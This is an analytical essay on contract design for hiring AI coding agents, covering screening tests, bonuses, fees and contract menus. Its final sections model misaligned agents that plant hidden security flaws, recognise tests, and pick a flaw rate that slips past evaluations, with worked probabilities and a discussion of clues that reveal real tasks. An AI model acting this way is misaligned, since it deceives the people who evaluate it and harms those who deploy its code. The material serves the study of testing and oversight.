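In the saturating curve that Sreenivas and Larson fitted to open-weight models, greater ability can mean a higher ceiling or a faster approach to it, so it does not always raise the return to effort. If two models approach their ceilings at the same rate, each extra token adds more to the model with the higher ceiling. But if one model is better only because it gets near its ceiling sooner, extra tokens soon add little to its performance. On the fitted curves for the MATH problems, a larger budget even reverses the ranking of the Llama and DeepSeek models.

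In their model, an operator without pay spends no tokens and produces nothing, so a test without a bonus would be worthless, however accurate. In the running example, a test can be worth something on its own only because idle agents sometimes succeed. For AI agents, the idle level is whatever performance the operator's cheapest acceptable setting delivers, which may be quite good on routine bugs and close to useless on difficult ones.

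A company can check which situation it is in by running its test at two budgets. If the gap between strong and weak candidates widens at the larger budget, a bonus will probably make the test more valuable. If the gap narrows, the company should compare the prices of the test and the bonus, and perhaps buy only one.

### Knowing the type or seeing the effort

The company could also pay for information about effort, for instance by inspecting the operator's logs. To compare the two kinds of information, suppose each is perfect and free. The payoffs for the running example, when half the candidates are strong, are as follows.

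| | Effort hidden | Effort observed |
|---|---|---|
| Type unknown | 5.625 | 6.5 |
| Type known | 7.2 | 8 |

If the company sees effort but not type, it pays 1 for proven effort and gets a working patch 75 per cent of the time, which gives 7.5 − 1 = 6.5. If it knows the type but can't see effort, it hires only strong agents and pays a bonus of 2, which gives 7.2. If it sees both effort and type, it hires strong agents and pays 1, which gives 9 − 1 = 8.

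When the company doesn't know an agent's type, observing effort is worth 0.875. The operators work either way, so the whole gain is rent the company no longer pays them. Knowing the type without observing effort is worth 1.575. Of this, 1.5 comes from better patches and 0.075 from lower rent, because the average agent in the mixed pool earns 0.875 above its cost and a strong agent at a bonus of 2 earns 0.8. If the company already observes effort, there is no rent left to save, so knowing the type adds only 1.5. The two kinds of information are therefore very slight substitutes. The test and the bonus are complements, because being able to pay for effort makes good selection more valuable.

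*Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (Zhang, 2025) proposes using AI-generated signals of both type and effort, and calls the combined improvement synergistic. Under its propositions, more precise signals reduce rents and raise welfare. This is plausible for each signal alone, but the propositions include no condition under which one signal raises the value of the other. In the running example, having one signal slightly lowers the value of the other.

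In the table, the company earns more by knowing the type than by observing effort only because many agents are weak and it can reject them. A company that had to take whatever agent its one vendor supplied would earn 5.85 by knowing the type and 6.5 by observing effort. A company that can choose its agents freely earns more by observing effort if over about 73 per cent of candidates are strong.

The order of purchase therefore matters. Once the company has the 90 per cent test, replacing it with a perfect one would add 0.56, while observing effort would add 1.06. Observing effort would have added 0.875 before the test. It would add more now because the weak agents that slipped through are idling, and a company that could see effort could pay them to work. The company also pays for a test only once per candidate, but it has to pay for inspection with each patch unless it can inspect at random.

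### What the published models assume

The closest published model is about hiring managers. Banker, Darrough and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Precontract Information About an Agent's Ability*, ask what an employer should pay for information it gets before offering a contract. Li (2020), in *Information Asymmetry Between Principal and Agent in Some Performance Evaluation Models*, sets out the mathematics. Output is the sum of ability, effort and noise. The employer offers two contracts, each with a salary and a share of output, and lowers the share in the contract meant for less able managers so that able ones won't choose it. Information about ability lets the employer limit this reduction to cases where it is unlikely to matter.

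They find that the information is worth less when output is noisier or the manager more averse to risk. Li's formula shows why. Suppose the manager's cost of effort is *ce*²/2, where *e* is effort and *c* a constant, *R* measures aversion to risk and *σ*² is the variance of output. For a manager of known ability, the best share is

1 / (1 + *cRσ*²),

and the value of information is proportional to the same fraction. Whatever makes performance pay weaker makes the information less valuable in the same proportion. In this model tests and incentives are complements in the strongest sense, because the employer never turns anyone away and uses what it learns only to adjust the pay. An employer that couldn't offer performance pay would have no use for the information.

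Their less expected result is that information becomes more valuable as the ability gap widens, but only up to a point, after which it becomes less valuable. The figures below are calculated by putting the running example's test into Li's formula, and are not among the findings. The left column shows the ability gap relative to the output that effort would add if the manager kept everything it produced. The right column shows the value of the test as a percentage of what the employer would earn from the effort of a manager of known ability.

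| Ability gap relative to effort | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 9 | 0% |

When the gap is very wide, the employer sets the less able manager's share to zero even without a test. A failed test still leaves a 10 per cent chance that the manager is able, and at a gap of 9 that is enough to keep the share at zero. The test is then worth nothing, because its result never changes the contract.

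Companies hiring AI agents should be wary of this conclusion because they can usually turn agents away, and when they can, a wide gap in ability is what makes a test valuable. The conclusion applies better to the company tied to one vendor, for which the test in the running example was worth only 0.06.

The result about noise doesn't carry over directly either. It depends on risk aversion, which matters little to an operator with thousands of jobs. With *R* at zero, noise drops out of the formula. In the running example, noise matters because unreliable checks raise the bonus. If the checks on the finished patch are wrong one time in five, the smallest bonuses are 3.33 and 4.17, and the test before hiring gains 1.18 instead of 1.015. The gain is larger because noise makes the higher bonus more expensive, so the company saves more when it can switch to the lower one. At high error rates, bonuses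 stop being worth paying and the gain from the test falls back to 0.8.

Banker and colleagues also assume that ability and effort add up, so that ability does not affect the return to effort. Li defends this by pointing out that taking logarithms turns a common multiplicative formula into a sum. But a company's earnings depend on the number of working patches, not the logarithm of that number, and the cases above show that the return to effort can decide whether the tools are complements. The assumption also leaves out the case in which a test makes bonuses unnecessary.

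In another chapter of Li's dissertation, pay depends directly on a noisy measure of ability as well as on the outcome. The more precise the measure is and the more strongly it responds to ability, the more weight the employer should give it. For an AI agent, that would mean writing the test score into the contract. The operator could then earn more just by doing better on the test, so the company would need to trust the score.

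The order of events in *Incentives and Selection* (Castro-Pires and Georgiadis, 2026) is closer to the company's. The firm announces a contract, workers decide whether to apply, an imperfect test screens them, and those hired choose their effort in private. The paper assumes that able workers have lower total and marginal costs of effort, so ability raises the return to effort. The firm's profit includes no charge for the test, and the paper examines how the contract should change while the test stays the same.

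Their formula for the share of strong agents among those hired is easier to read as odds, meaning the number of strong agents for each weak one. The odds are a product of three ratios,

(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*r*ₕ / *r*ₗ) × (*G*ₕ / *G*ₗ),

where *p* is the strong share in the population, *r*ₕ and *r*ₗ are the pass rates of strong and weak agents, and *G*ₕ and *G*ₗ are the shares of each type that apply. In the running example these are 1, 9 and 1, which gives nine strong agents for each weak one. The last ratio is 1 because every agent's outside option is zero and so all of them apply at any bonus. If operators had better things to do with their strong agents, cutting the bonus from 2.5 to 2 after the test could lower that ratio and undo part of what the test achieved.

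## How the terms offered decide which agents come forward

Suppose an operator with a strong agent can earn 1 per job from other customers, but an operator with a weak agent can earn nothing elsewhere. At a bonus of 2.5, the strong agent expects 1.25 and applies. At a bonus of 2, it expects only 0.8, so strong agents stay away. The company then hires weak agents that idle, and it keeps 1.6 per patch instead of the 6.64 it expected after the test. A bonus of about 2.22 would attract the strong agents again, but the company would keep 6.46, slightly less than the 6.53 it keeps at 2.5, so the test no longer justifies a lower bonus.

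### When higher pay attracts the wrong agents

In Castro-Pires and Georgiadis's model, outside options also vary among agents of the same type, and strong agents' options are on the whole at least as good as those of weak agents. Each agent knows its own outside option and applies if the job is worth at least as much. The company has a fixed number of identical jobs and fills them at random from the applicants who pass its test.

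A change in pay leaves the mix of the population and the pass rates alone, so it affects the odds of hiring a strong agent only through the ratio of strong to weak application rates, *G*ₕ / *G*ₗ. If those rates change by Δ*G*ₕ and Δ*G*ₗ, selection improves when

(*G*ₕ + Δ*G*ₕ) / (*G*ₗ + Δ*G*ₗ) > *G*ₕ / *G*ₗ,

and multiplying out gives

Δ*G*ₕ / *G*ₕ > Δ*G*ₗ / *G*ₗ.

So the number of strong applicants must increase by a larger percentage than the number of weak ones. This condition doesn't depend on the test's accuracy or the share of strong agents in the population.

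Steeper pay can fail this condition even though strong agents gain more from it, as a small example shows. The company pays a rate *α* per unit of output, and producing *e* units costs the agent *e*²/(2*θ*), where *θ* is higher for strong agents. The agent's best choice is *e* = *αθ*, which leaves it with *α*²*θ*/2. Let *θ* be 6 for strong agents and 4 for weak ones, and let outside options be spread evenly from 1 to 11 for both types. The company, which values a unit of output at more than 1.2, raises the rate from 1 to 1.2.

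| | Weak agents | Strong agents | Strong rate ÷ weak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff at a rate of 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Share applying at a rate of 1 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Payoff at a rate of 1.2 | 2.88 | 4.32 | |
| Share applying at a rate of 1.2 | 18.8% | 33.2% | 1.77 |
| Increase in applications | 88% | 66% | |

Strong agents gain more and apply in greater numbers, but the number of weak applicants grows by a larger percentage because so few applied before. If half the population is strong, the strong share of applicants drops from 66.7 to 63.8 per cent. With the running example's test, the strong share of those hired drops from 94.7 to 94.1 per cent. A more accurate test makes the drop smaller but can't turn it into a rise.

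The result depends on where outside options begin. If they ran from 0 to 10, raising the rate would increase applications from both types by 44 per cent and leave selection unchanged. Steeper pay would improve selection a great deal if strong agents had more offers. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis include a version in which an agent's outside option is the best of several offers. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and weak agents get one offer while strong agents get three. Raising the rate then lifts weak applications from 20 to 28.8 per cent and strong ones from 2.7 to 8.1 per cent, so the ratio of strong to weak roughly doubles.

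A flat increase in pay is usually worse for selection than a steeper rate. In the table's example, adding a flat fee of 1 to the original rate would double applications from weak agents and raise those from strong agents by half, cutting the ratio of strong to weak applicants from 2 to 1.5. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis find that flat increases worsen selection under many common distributions of outside options, including the normal and the exponential.

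A company that knows nothing about outside options can be sure of better selection only if the new contract makes strong agents better off and weak ones worse off. For any change that moves both types' payoffs in the same direction, Castro-Pires and Georgiadis construct outside options under which selection gets worse. Raising the bonus and cutting the fixed fee can move the payoffs in opposite directions. In the running example, replacing a fee of 0.75 and a bonus of 2.5 with no fee and a bonus of 3.5 raises the strong agent's payoff from 2 to 2.15 and lowers the weak agent's from 1.25 to 1.1. The company must already be paying a fee to do this, because limited liability prevents it from cutting the fee below zero. If agents are risk-averse, the change can still fail, because tying pay more closely to results also exposes strong agents to more risk.

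### Checking the pass rate

A company rarely knows its applicants' outside options. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis prove that it can still tell whether a new contract has improved selection from the share of applicants who pass the test. Strong agents pass more often, so a higher pass rate means a stronger pool. The company needs to know how accurate the test is only if it wants to measure how much selection has changed. In the example above, the pass rate drops from 63.3 to 61.1 per cent. With fewer than about 3,500 applicants at each rate of pay, chance could easily hide a drop of that size, so the check suits a large marketplace better than a company with one vacancy.

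If the company also knows the two pass rates, each type's pattern of output and the workers' attitude to risk, it can use one small experiment with pay to predict how any other small change in pay would affect selection. With a further assumption about how effort affects output, it can find the most profitable small change, accounting for the extra effort, the new mix of workers and the higher wage bill.

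The check assumes that each type's pass rate stays the same when pay changes, which is doubtful for AI agents. Operators choose how much computing to spend on a test, and a better-paid job gives them a reason to spend more. Suppose higher pay leads weak agents' operators to spend enough to double those agents' pass rate from 10 to 20 per cent. The overall pass rate then rises to 64.7 per cent, while strong agents' share of those hired falls from 94.7 to 88.8 per cent. A company could avoid this error by fixing the computing budget for the test or running the test itself.

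### What happened at Safelite

The best-known evidence on performance pay and selection comes from Lazear's (2000) *Performance Pay and Productivity*, a study of Safelite, a windshield repair company that switched from hourly wages to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent, and profits rose too. According to Castro-Pires and Georgiadis, about half of the increase in output came from attracting more productive installers and the other half from existing installers working harder.

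Safelite had planned to cut its guaranteed minimum wage by 30 per cent at the same time, but kept it because it feared resignations and a union drive. Nobody was therefore worse off, and in that situation better selection does not necessarily follow from the theory. The guaranteed minimum may even have improved selection, because installers too slow to earn more than the minimum gained nothing from piece rates and so had little extra reason to apply.

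Results from other workplaces are mixed. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis cite studies that found better selection in sales and the civil service, and studies in rural Malawi and Uganda that found selection did not improve or got worse. All of this evidence concerns people, who normally give up one job to take another.

### Charging for the test

In the model so far, applying is free, so an agent that will probably fail the test loses nothing by taking it. With a fee, such an agent has something to lose, and the test's accuracy also affects who applies.

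*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) studies the problem through drug approval, where a firm pays for a trial and may sell the drug if the trial succeeds. Suppose passing earns 100 and a worthless agent passes 5 per cent of the time. That agent expects to earn 5 from taking the test, so any fee above 5 deters it if it is risk-neutral. An agent that passes 80 per cent of the time expects to earn 80 and will pay any fee below that. In general, the fee must be above *fR* to deter worthless agents, where *R* is the prize and *f* is the false-pass rate.

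Whether a test deters bad candidates therefore depends on how much passing is worth to them. Suppose a drug trial costs $10 million and passes a useless drug 5 per cent of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, the maker of a useless drug can expect only $5 million from the trial and will not run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the expected return is $50 million and the maker will. A company that starts offering larger contracts needs a stricter test or a higher fee, even if the agents are the same.

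In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), if an agent finds it worthwhile to take part, so does every more effective agent. There is therefore a minimum effectiveness for taking part. Making the test easier lowers that minimum, so less effective agents take part too.

The company with the billing bug could deter weak agents by charging a fee to take its test. Suppose the job is ten patches at a bonus of 2. The strong agent would earn 8 from the job and passes the test nine times in ten, so taking the test is worth 7.2 to it. The weak agent would idle, earn 4, and pass one time in ten, so the test is worth only 0.4 to it. Any fee between 0.4 and 7.2 leaves only strong candidates, and a test that is right 90 per cent of the time then selects as well as a perfect one.

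Instead of charging a fee, the company could stop reimbursing operators for the cost of the test. If the test consists of five old bugs and attempting them properly costs the operator 5, strong agents would still apply, for an expected gain of 2.2. They would not apply for a job of a single patch, which is worth only 0.8 to them. The cost also has to be unavoidable. A drug trial costs roughly the same whether or not the drug works, but an operator could submit five careless patches for almost nothing and hope to pass.

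Risk aversion makes weak agents easier to keep out, but it can also deter good ones because they could lose the fee through bad luck. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extends the model to risk-averse agents and to prizes of uncertain size. As with bonuses, risk matters less to an AI operator with thousands of jobs.

Fees also work with payments that rise gradually with the evidence. To deter every worthless agent, the contract must pay such an agent no more than the fee on average. Statisticians call a score an e-value if it averages at most 1 when the agent is worthless, so every deterring contract pays the fee multiplied by an e-value. For example, with a fee of 5 and a prize of 100, a worthless agent receives 20 times the fee one time in twenty.

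If an agent can keep trying until it passes, a fee set for one attempt is too low. A worthless agent that can retake a 5 per cent test twenty times for a single fee has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, solve this by basing payment on a score that measures accumulated evidence. A worthless agent's chance of ever reaching a score of *a* is at most 1/*a*, whenever it chooses to stop. If the company pays *r* when the score first reaches *a*, a worthless agent therefore receives at most *r*/*a* on average. For a fee of 5, the company could pay 50 when the score reaches 20 and another 250 when it reaches 100, because a worthless agent would receive at most 50/20 + 250/100 = 5 on average.

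### Letting agents choose their own test

So far every agent has faced the same terms. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) instead offers a menu of tests, each with its own pass mark, fee and prize. An agent's type in this model is its own estimate of the chance that it is worthless. This fits an operator that has run a few experiments on its agent but not enough to be sure whether it is any good.

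In an invented example with two types of agent, the confident type thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of being worthless, and the doubtful type thinks it has a 60 per cent chance. The prize for passing either test is 100.

| | Strict test, fee 20 | Lenient test, fee 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate if worthless | 1% | 5% |
| Pass rate if good | 50% | 80% |
| Confident agent's expected profit | 20.2 | 25 |
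| Doubtful agent's expected profit | 0.6 | −5 |

Each agent does best by choosing the test meant for it, so the company learns its type from its choice. Matching tests to types also improves the testing. Of the doubtful agents that pass the strict test, 2.9 per cent are worthless, compared with 8.6 per cent if they had taken the lenient one. Confident agents pass the lenient test 65 per cent of the time instead of 40, and only 1.5 per cent of those that pass are worthless.

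The confident agent keeps a profit of 25 because it could always take the strict test and make 20.2. This profit is an information rent, which the company has to leave to an agent that could gain by posing as a worse one. The agent would make 20.2 with the strict test alone, so the menu adds only 4.8, and raising the lenient fee to 44.7 would reduce that to 0.1. Shi and colleagues prove in general that the company can make the extra cost of a menu over a single test as small as it likes. The better types get much of their reward as an easier test, which also benefits the company.

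That result holds only if the company can set fees and knows each test's error rates, and if agents cannot influence the outcome.

### Menus for the work itself

When a menu also has to motivate effort, the company usually gives something up. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole set out the classic case in a 1986 model of procurement. In a version adapted to AI agents, the company reimburses the operator's computing bill and pays something on top. The bill is *β* − *e*, where *β* is what the job would cost if the operator didn't try to economise and *e* is the saving from effort. The effort costs the operator *e*²/2. For strong agents, *β* is lower by 0.2. The company sees the bill but can't tell how much of it is due to ability and how much to effort.

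If it knew each agent's type, the company would ask for *e* = 1, the point at which a little more saving costs as much as it is worth. It would set a target bill for each type and pay *e*²/2 on top, just enough to cover the effort. Without that knowledge, it has to worry that a strong agent will take the weak agent's contract. The strong agent can reach the weak agent's target with 0.2 less effort and keep the difference,

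*e*²/2 − (*e* − 0.2)²/2 = 0.2*e* − 0.02.

The company must therefore leave the strong agent this much rent in its own contract. The less it asks of weak agents, the smaller the rent becomes. With a strong share *s*, the company chooses the weak agent's effort to maximise

(1 − *s*)(*e* − *e*²/2) − *s*(0.2*e* − 0.02),

which gives

*e* = 1 − 0.2*s* / (1 − *s*).

| Share of strong agents | Weak agent's effort | Strong agent's effort | Strong agent's rent |
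|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.06 |

When strong agents are common, the company often pays the rent and seldom benefits from weak agents' effort, so it weakens the weak agents' incentives. A screening test has the same effect because it raises the share of strong agents among those who receive the offer. Weak agents that pass a good test therefore get weaker incentives than they would have without it, as they did when the single bonus fell from 2.5 to 2.

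### When one contract is enough

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the bill doesn't depend on chance, so the company can withhold payment whenever the operator misses its target. The company can't be so strict when a patch may work or fail by luck, and offering a menu of contracts may then bring it no benefit. In *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, Gottlieb and Moreira (2022) prove that a single contract is best for risk-neutral agents under limited liability if the outcomes satisfy a condition called multiplicative separability. This condition always holds when there are only two outcomes, however the agents differ in ability and cost of effort.

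They find a similar result when outcomes have many levels. If better results are also always stronger evidence of effort, and the principal's payoff is not allowed to fall as output rises, the best mechanism is a single debt contract, in which the principal keeps all the value up to a fixed amount and the agent keeps the rest.

Gottlieb and Moreira's main results assume that limited liability, not the agent's outside option, sets the minimum the company can pay. Their supplement covers cases in which the outside option matters, as it did for the strong agent that could earn 1 elsewhere.

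Two papers from 2025 describe cases in which menus do better. In one, *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, the agent can choose any pattern of results, at a cost, instead of just a level of effort. The principal can then separate types by limiting the range of results that each contract rewards fully. A contract for weak agents might stop rewarding results above a certain value, which makes it unattractive to strong agents that could produce them.

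When the cost of a result rises ever more steeply with its value, the paper gives an exact test for whether a menu of contracts is better than a single one. The principal works out which contract it would offer each type of agent if it could tell them apart. A menu is better if the weak agent's contract would be steeper than the strong agent's; otherwise, a single contract is best. In the running example, the weak agent needs the larger bonus, 2.5 instead of 2, so a menu might help if patches had many possible values.

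In *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025) study a buyer and a seller and find that effort can help separate efficient sellers from inefficient ones. Efficient sellers may come close to the ideal level of effort, while inefficient ones face greater distortions. The pattern resembles Laffont and Tirole's, even though the seller now has limited liability.

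The gain from a menu can be large. *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues, 2024) constructs cases in which the best menu earns more than the best single contract by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of actions open to the agent. These are worst cases, with costs and probabilities that grow or shrink exponentially. The paper also cites reports that construction firms don't use menus and mostly sign simple fixed-price or cost-plus contracts.

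Computational difficulty may be one reason. According to *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022), finding a menu that comes within any fixed factor of the best is computationally hard, even with only four possible outcomes. The problem becomes manageable with two outcomes or a small, fixed number of types. It is also manageable if the company may use a lottery to decide which payments apply after the agent has reported its type, but few buyers would want to explain such a lottery to a supplier.

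### Operators and their computing capacity

A person who takes a job usually gives up another job, while an AI operator that takes a task gives up another use of the same processors. The value of that other use changes with demand. The operator gives up little when processors are idle, but when they are fully used, each token generated for one customer displaces a token that another customer would have paid for.

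This makes the outside option behave more like a cost of effort than like a rival job offer. Suppose that at busy times the computing needed for a proper repair could earn 1.5 from other customers, instead of costing 1. The smallest bonus that makes the strong agent work rises from 2 to 3. If the company still offers 2.5, the operator will accept the job and idle, because it expects to make 1 by idling and only 0.75 by working. A human contractor with a better offer would probably have turned the job down, and the company would at least have known that its offer was too low.

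*Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) models agents that differ only in what a unit of effort costs them. The company knows what each level of effort produces but not this cost. If costs are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the best menu assigns each agent the effort that would be efficient if its costs were twice as high. Suppose a quick run is worth 5 and takes one unit of computing, and a thorough run is worth 8 and takes three. The thorough run is efficient for any operator whose computing costs less than 1.5 per unit, but under the best menu only operators with costs below 0.75 do it. The rest do the quick run, which reduces what low-cost operators can gain by claiming high costs.

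This model fits operators that run the same open-weight model on different hardware. It doesn't cover differences in ability. An operator's cost may also change by the hour, so a menu that sorted operators correctly at first might sort them wrongly later in the day.

A company also learns little from an operator's decision to apply, because taking one more job rarely stops the operator from taking others. An operator can send the same agent to every company that advertises a task, at almost no cost, and decide later how much computing to use on each job. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis assume instead that agents with good alternatives stay away. If everyone applies at any rate of pay, changing the pay cannot improve or worsen selection. The company could still learn something from which operators accept the job after passing the screening, but an operator has little reason to refuse if it can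 accept and then do no work.

Free applications can also attract so many weak entries that most candidates that pass a good test are weak. In the running example, half the candidates are strong, and the test raises their share to 90 per cent among those that pass. If each operator with a weak agent entered it under nineteen names, only one candidate in twenty would be strong, and the same test would raise the share to 32 per cent. The company would also have to test about seven candidates for each hire instead of two.

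A small fee would stop this, because an operator would have to pay it for every name. For the ten-patch job, each attempt is worth 0.4 to an operator with a weak agent. A deposit of 1, refunded if the agent passed, would cost that operator 0.9 per attempt on average, but would cost an operator with a strong agent only 0.1. Strictly speaking, a deposit breaks the rule of limited liability, but a large operator could easily afford one of this size.

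## Tests that an agent might recognise as tests

Deposits and bonuses work on an operator because it wants money, but training may have given the AI system an aim that money does not affect. For example, some of the agents on offer might fix the company's billing bug but hide a security flaw in the patch. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) consider a similar case, in which a coding assistant may write insecure code on purpose because of goals it acquired in training or because someone tampered with its training data.

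The hidden type is now the agent's aim. An agent is aligned if it has the same aim as the principal, and misaligned otherwise. A bigger bonus doesn't help against a misaligned agent, because the money goes to the operator, who may not know that the agent is misaligned.

### What an agent can fake

A test can reveal ability because a weak agent can't fake a correct repair. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) bases its model on the premise that an agent can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks. Good behaviour is easier to fake, since any agent that can plant a flaw can also leave it out.

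A misaligned agent that recognises a test can therefore pass it as often as an aligned one. By Bayes' rule, if both types pass at the same rate, the share of aligned agents among those that pass is the same as before the test. Kovařík and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Like that software, an AI agent needs no desires for the argument to apply, as long as it behaves as if it were planning. The argument also assumes that the agent can tell tests from real work and that only the outcome of the real work matters to it. Even then, a good result on a recognised test still shows that the agent has at least that much ability.

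Bergemann and colleagues analyse an example in which the results of an evaluation determine what an agent may do once deployed. If more capable agents are also less biased, the principal does as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias, because agents can earn wide permissions only by proving an ability that the more biased ones lack. If more capable agents are more biased, the evaluation doesn't help, because those agents can pretend to be weak. The principal can then do no better than give every agent the same permissions.

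### Hiding which task is real

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, propose keeping the agent from knowing which task is real. The principal first commits to a number of tests and a rule for whether to deploy the agent after each possible set of results. The agent knows its own type and the rules. In each test it chooses between a good act and a bad one, and if deployed, it faces the same choice once more in the real task. An aligned agent always chooses the good act. The principal can't restrict the agent's choices or punish it, only refuse to deploy it.

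The agent has no memory of earlier rounds, which game theorists call imperfect recall. A company can arrange this by starting a fresh copy of an AI agent for each task, though it would be a strange assumption about a human worker. Every test also looks like the real task, so the agent can't tell where it is in the sequence and has to act badly with the same probability in every round.

When agents cannot tell a test from the real task, testing has two effects, screening and discipline. Screening removes some misaligned agents during testing, because an agent willing to act badly in the real task will sometimes do so in a test. Discipline makes the remaining misaligned agents behave better once deployed. They have to behave well much of the time to have a chance of reaching the real task, and they can't tell when they have reached it.

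### A simplified case

The following case simplifies the paper's model. The company gives an agent *n* test bugs and then one real bug. A single flawed patch in the tests ends the agent's chances, and a misaligned agent gains only from a flaw in the real patch. If it plants a flaw with probability *p* each time, the chance that it gets through the tests and then does harm is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ × *p*.

A higher *p* makes harm more likely if the agent reaches the real task, but makes it less likely to get there. The agent does best when 1 − *p* = *np*, which gives

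*p* = 1 / (*n* + 1).

| Tests | Chance of a flaw in each patch | Chance of passing every test | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 8.2% |
| 9 | 10% | 39% | 3.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 37% | 0.4% |

The first few tests screen out most of the misaligned agents that testing can catch. About 37 per cent of misaligned agents pass however many tests the company adds, so further tests reduce harm almost entirely through discipline. If half the candidates are misaligned, 28 per cent of those that pass nine tests are misaligned.

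A company that ignored planning would greatly underestimate the chance that an agent with a clean record is misaligned. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent that passes 1,000 tests. If half of all agents were misaligned, and misaligned agents planted a flaw in a fixed 1 per cent of patches, the probability that this agent was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. If misaligned agents choose their rate as in the simplified case, the probability is about 27 per cent.

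### When behaving well is costly to the agent

In the main model of Chen and colleagues, a misaligned agent would rather be rejected than do the real task well. Doing it well costs the agent 1, and acting badly earns it *R*. With *N* tests and a rule that one bad act means rejection, it acts well with probability

*N* / (*N* + 1) × *R* / (*R* + 1).

The rate at which the agent acts well never exceeds *R* / (*R* + 1), because above that rate the agent would lose by being deployed. If *R* is 3, the agent acts well at most 75 per cent of the time, so it has at least a 25 per cent chance of failing each test. About 2.9 per cent of such agents would pass nine tests, compared with 39 per cent in the simplified case.

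Whether the company should aim for screening or discipline also depends on its own payoffs. If it gains *G* from a good act and loses 1 from a bad one, it profits from a misaligned agent that acts well with a probability above 1 / (*G* + 1). If *R* is at most 1/*G*, no rate of good behaviour benefits both sides, and the company can do no better than reject every misaligned agent. If *R* is higher, a disciplined misaligned agent can be worth deploying.

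Chen and colleagues prove that a principal that can commit to its rule can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable payoff by running enough tests. When screening is best, the principal deploys only agents that acted well in every test. When discipline is best, it deploys any agent whose share of good acts reaches a cutoff just below *R* / (*R* + 1). With *R* at 3, *G* at 1 and half the agents misaligned, the cutoff is just below 75 per cent, and the company's payoff approaches 0.75 per candidate, compared with 0.5 if it rejected every misaligned agent.

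Screening is more likely to be the right aim for hidden security flaws. If a flaw costs the company 100 times what a clean patch earns it, *G* is 0.01, and discipline is best only if *R* is above 100.

### If the company can change its mind

The screening result holds even if the company cannot commit to its rule in advance. After enough tests, the company wants to do what the rule requires, which is to deploy an agent with a spotless record and reject one that it has caught.

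Discipline is harder to sustain, because a company that can change its mind would also deploy an agent it had caught misbehaving if that agent still behaved well often enough to be profitable. An agent that foresaw this would have no reason to behave. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment the company can earn no more in equilibrium than it would by rejecting every misaligned agent. In the example, the company reaches this limit with two tests. Misaligned agents then act well half the time, so the quarter of them that pass both tests bring the company neither a gain nor a loss on average.

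The company can also choose the number of tests at random, so that even an agent that remembers earlier rounds can't tell which one is the real task. If any number from zero to nine is equally likely, an agent that acts badly in one round of its choice has a one in ten chance of hitting the real task. If the company can commit to following the draw, this method also approaches the best achievable payoff as the range widens. But the draw will sometimes require the company to deploy an agent without testing it, and a suspicious company would refuse. Chen and colleagues prove that if the agent remembers and the company can't commit, testing does no better than deploying or rejecting the agent based on the company's initial beliefs.

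### Clues about which task is real

The results so far assume that the agent has no idea whether a task is real, but another theorem allows for clues. With enough tests, a principal that can commit still screens out misaligned agents almost perfectly, as long as every clue the agent might see also appears in each test with at least a minimum probability. An agent that dislikes behaving well will act badly after at least one kind of clue, and that clue will come up many times in a long enough series of tests. More accurate clues make screening slower. In one version, the minimum number of tests is proportional to *τ* / (1 − *τ*), where *τ* is the probability that a clue seen in a test is correct. Raising *τ* from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies that minimum by 11.

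The condition rules out any clue that proves a task is real. Suppose one real task in ten in the simplified case contains such proof. With nine or more tests, a misaligned agent does best to behave well unless it sees the proof. The chance of harm then stays at 10 per cent however many tests the company adds. Without the clue, it would be 3.9 per cent at nine tests and would keep falling as tests were added. An agent that gives up a lot by behaving well may do better not to wait for proof. When *R* is 3, adding tests still screens out such an agent if fewer than a quarter of real tasks contain proof.

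### What a reward would add

The model has no payments, but an appendix to the paper covers misaligned agents that would rather do the task well than be rejected. The principal can then get them to behave well every time, or almost every time, even without commitment.

The same formulas show how a reward and tests would work together. Suppose a misaligned agent gains *R* from planting a flaw in the real patch and gets a reward of *L* for leaving it clean. After *n* tests, it always behaves well if *L* is at least *R* / (*n* + 1). Without tests, the reward would have to be at least *R*. With nine tests, a tenth of *R* is enough, and adding that reward lowers the chance of harm from 3.9 per cent to zero. The difficulty is finding a reward that the agent itself values; a bonus paid to its operator wouldn't count.

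### Do agents plan this way?

Chen and colleagues assume that the agent works out its best probability in advance and sticks to it. They need this assumption because some otherwise reasonable decision rules would lead a forgetful agent to abandon its plan halfway through. Their agent also cares about its own deployment. They note that it might be less disciplined if the principal could deploy another agent with similar aims after it failed. That is a real possibility when many operators run the same model.

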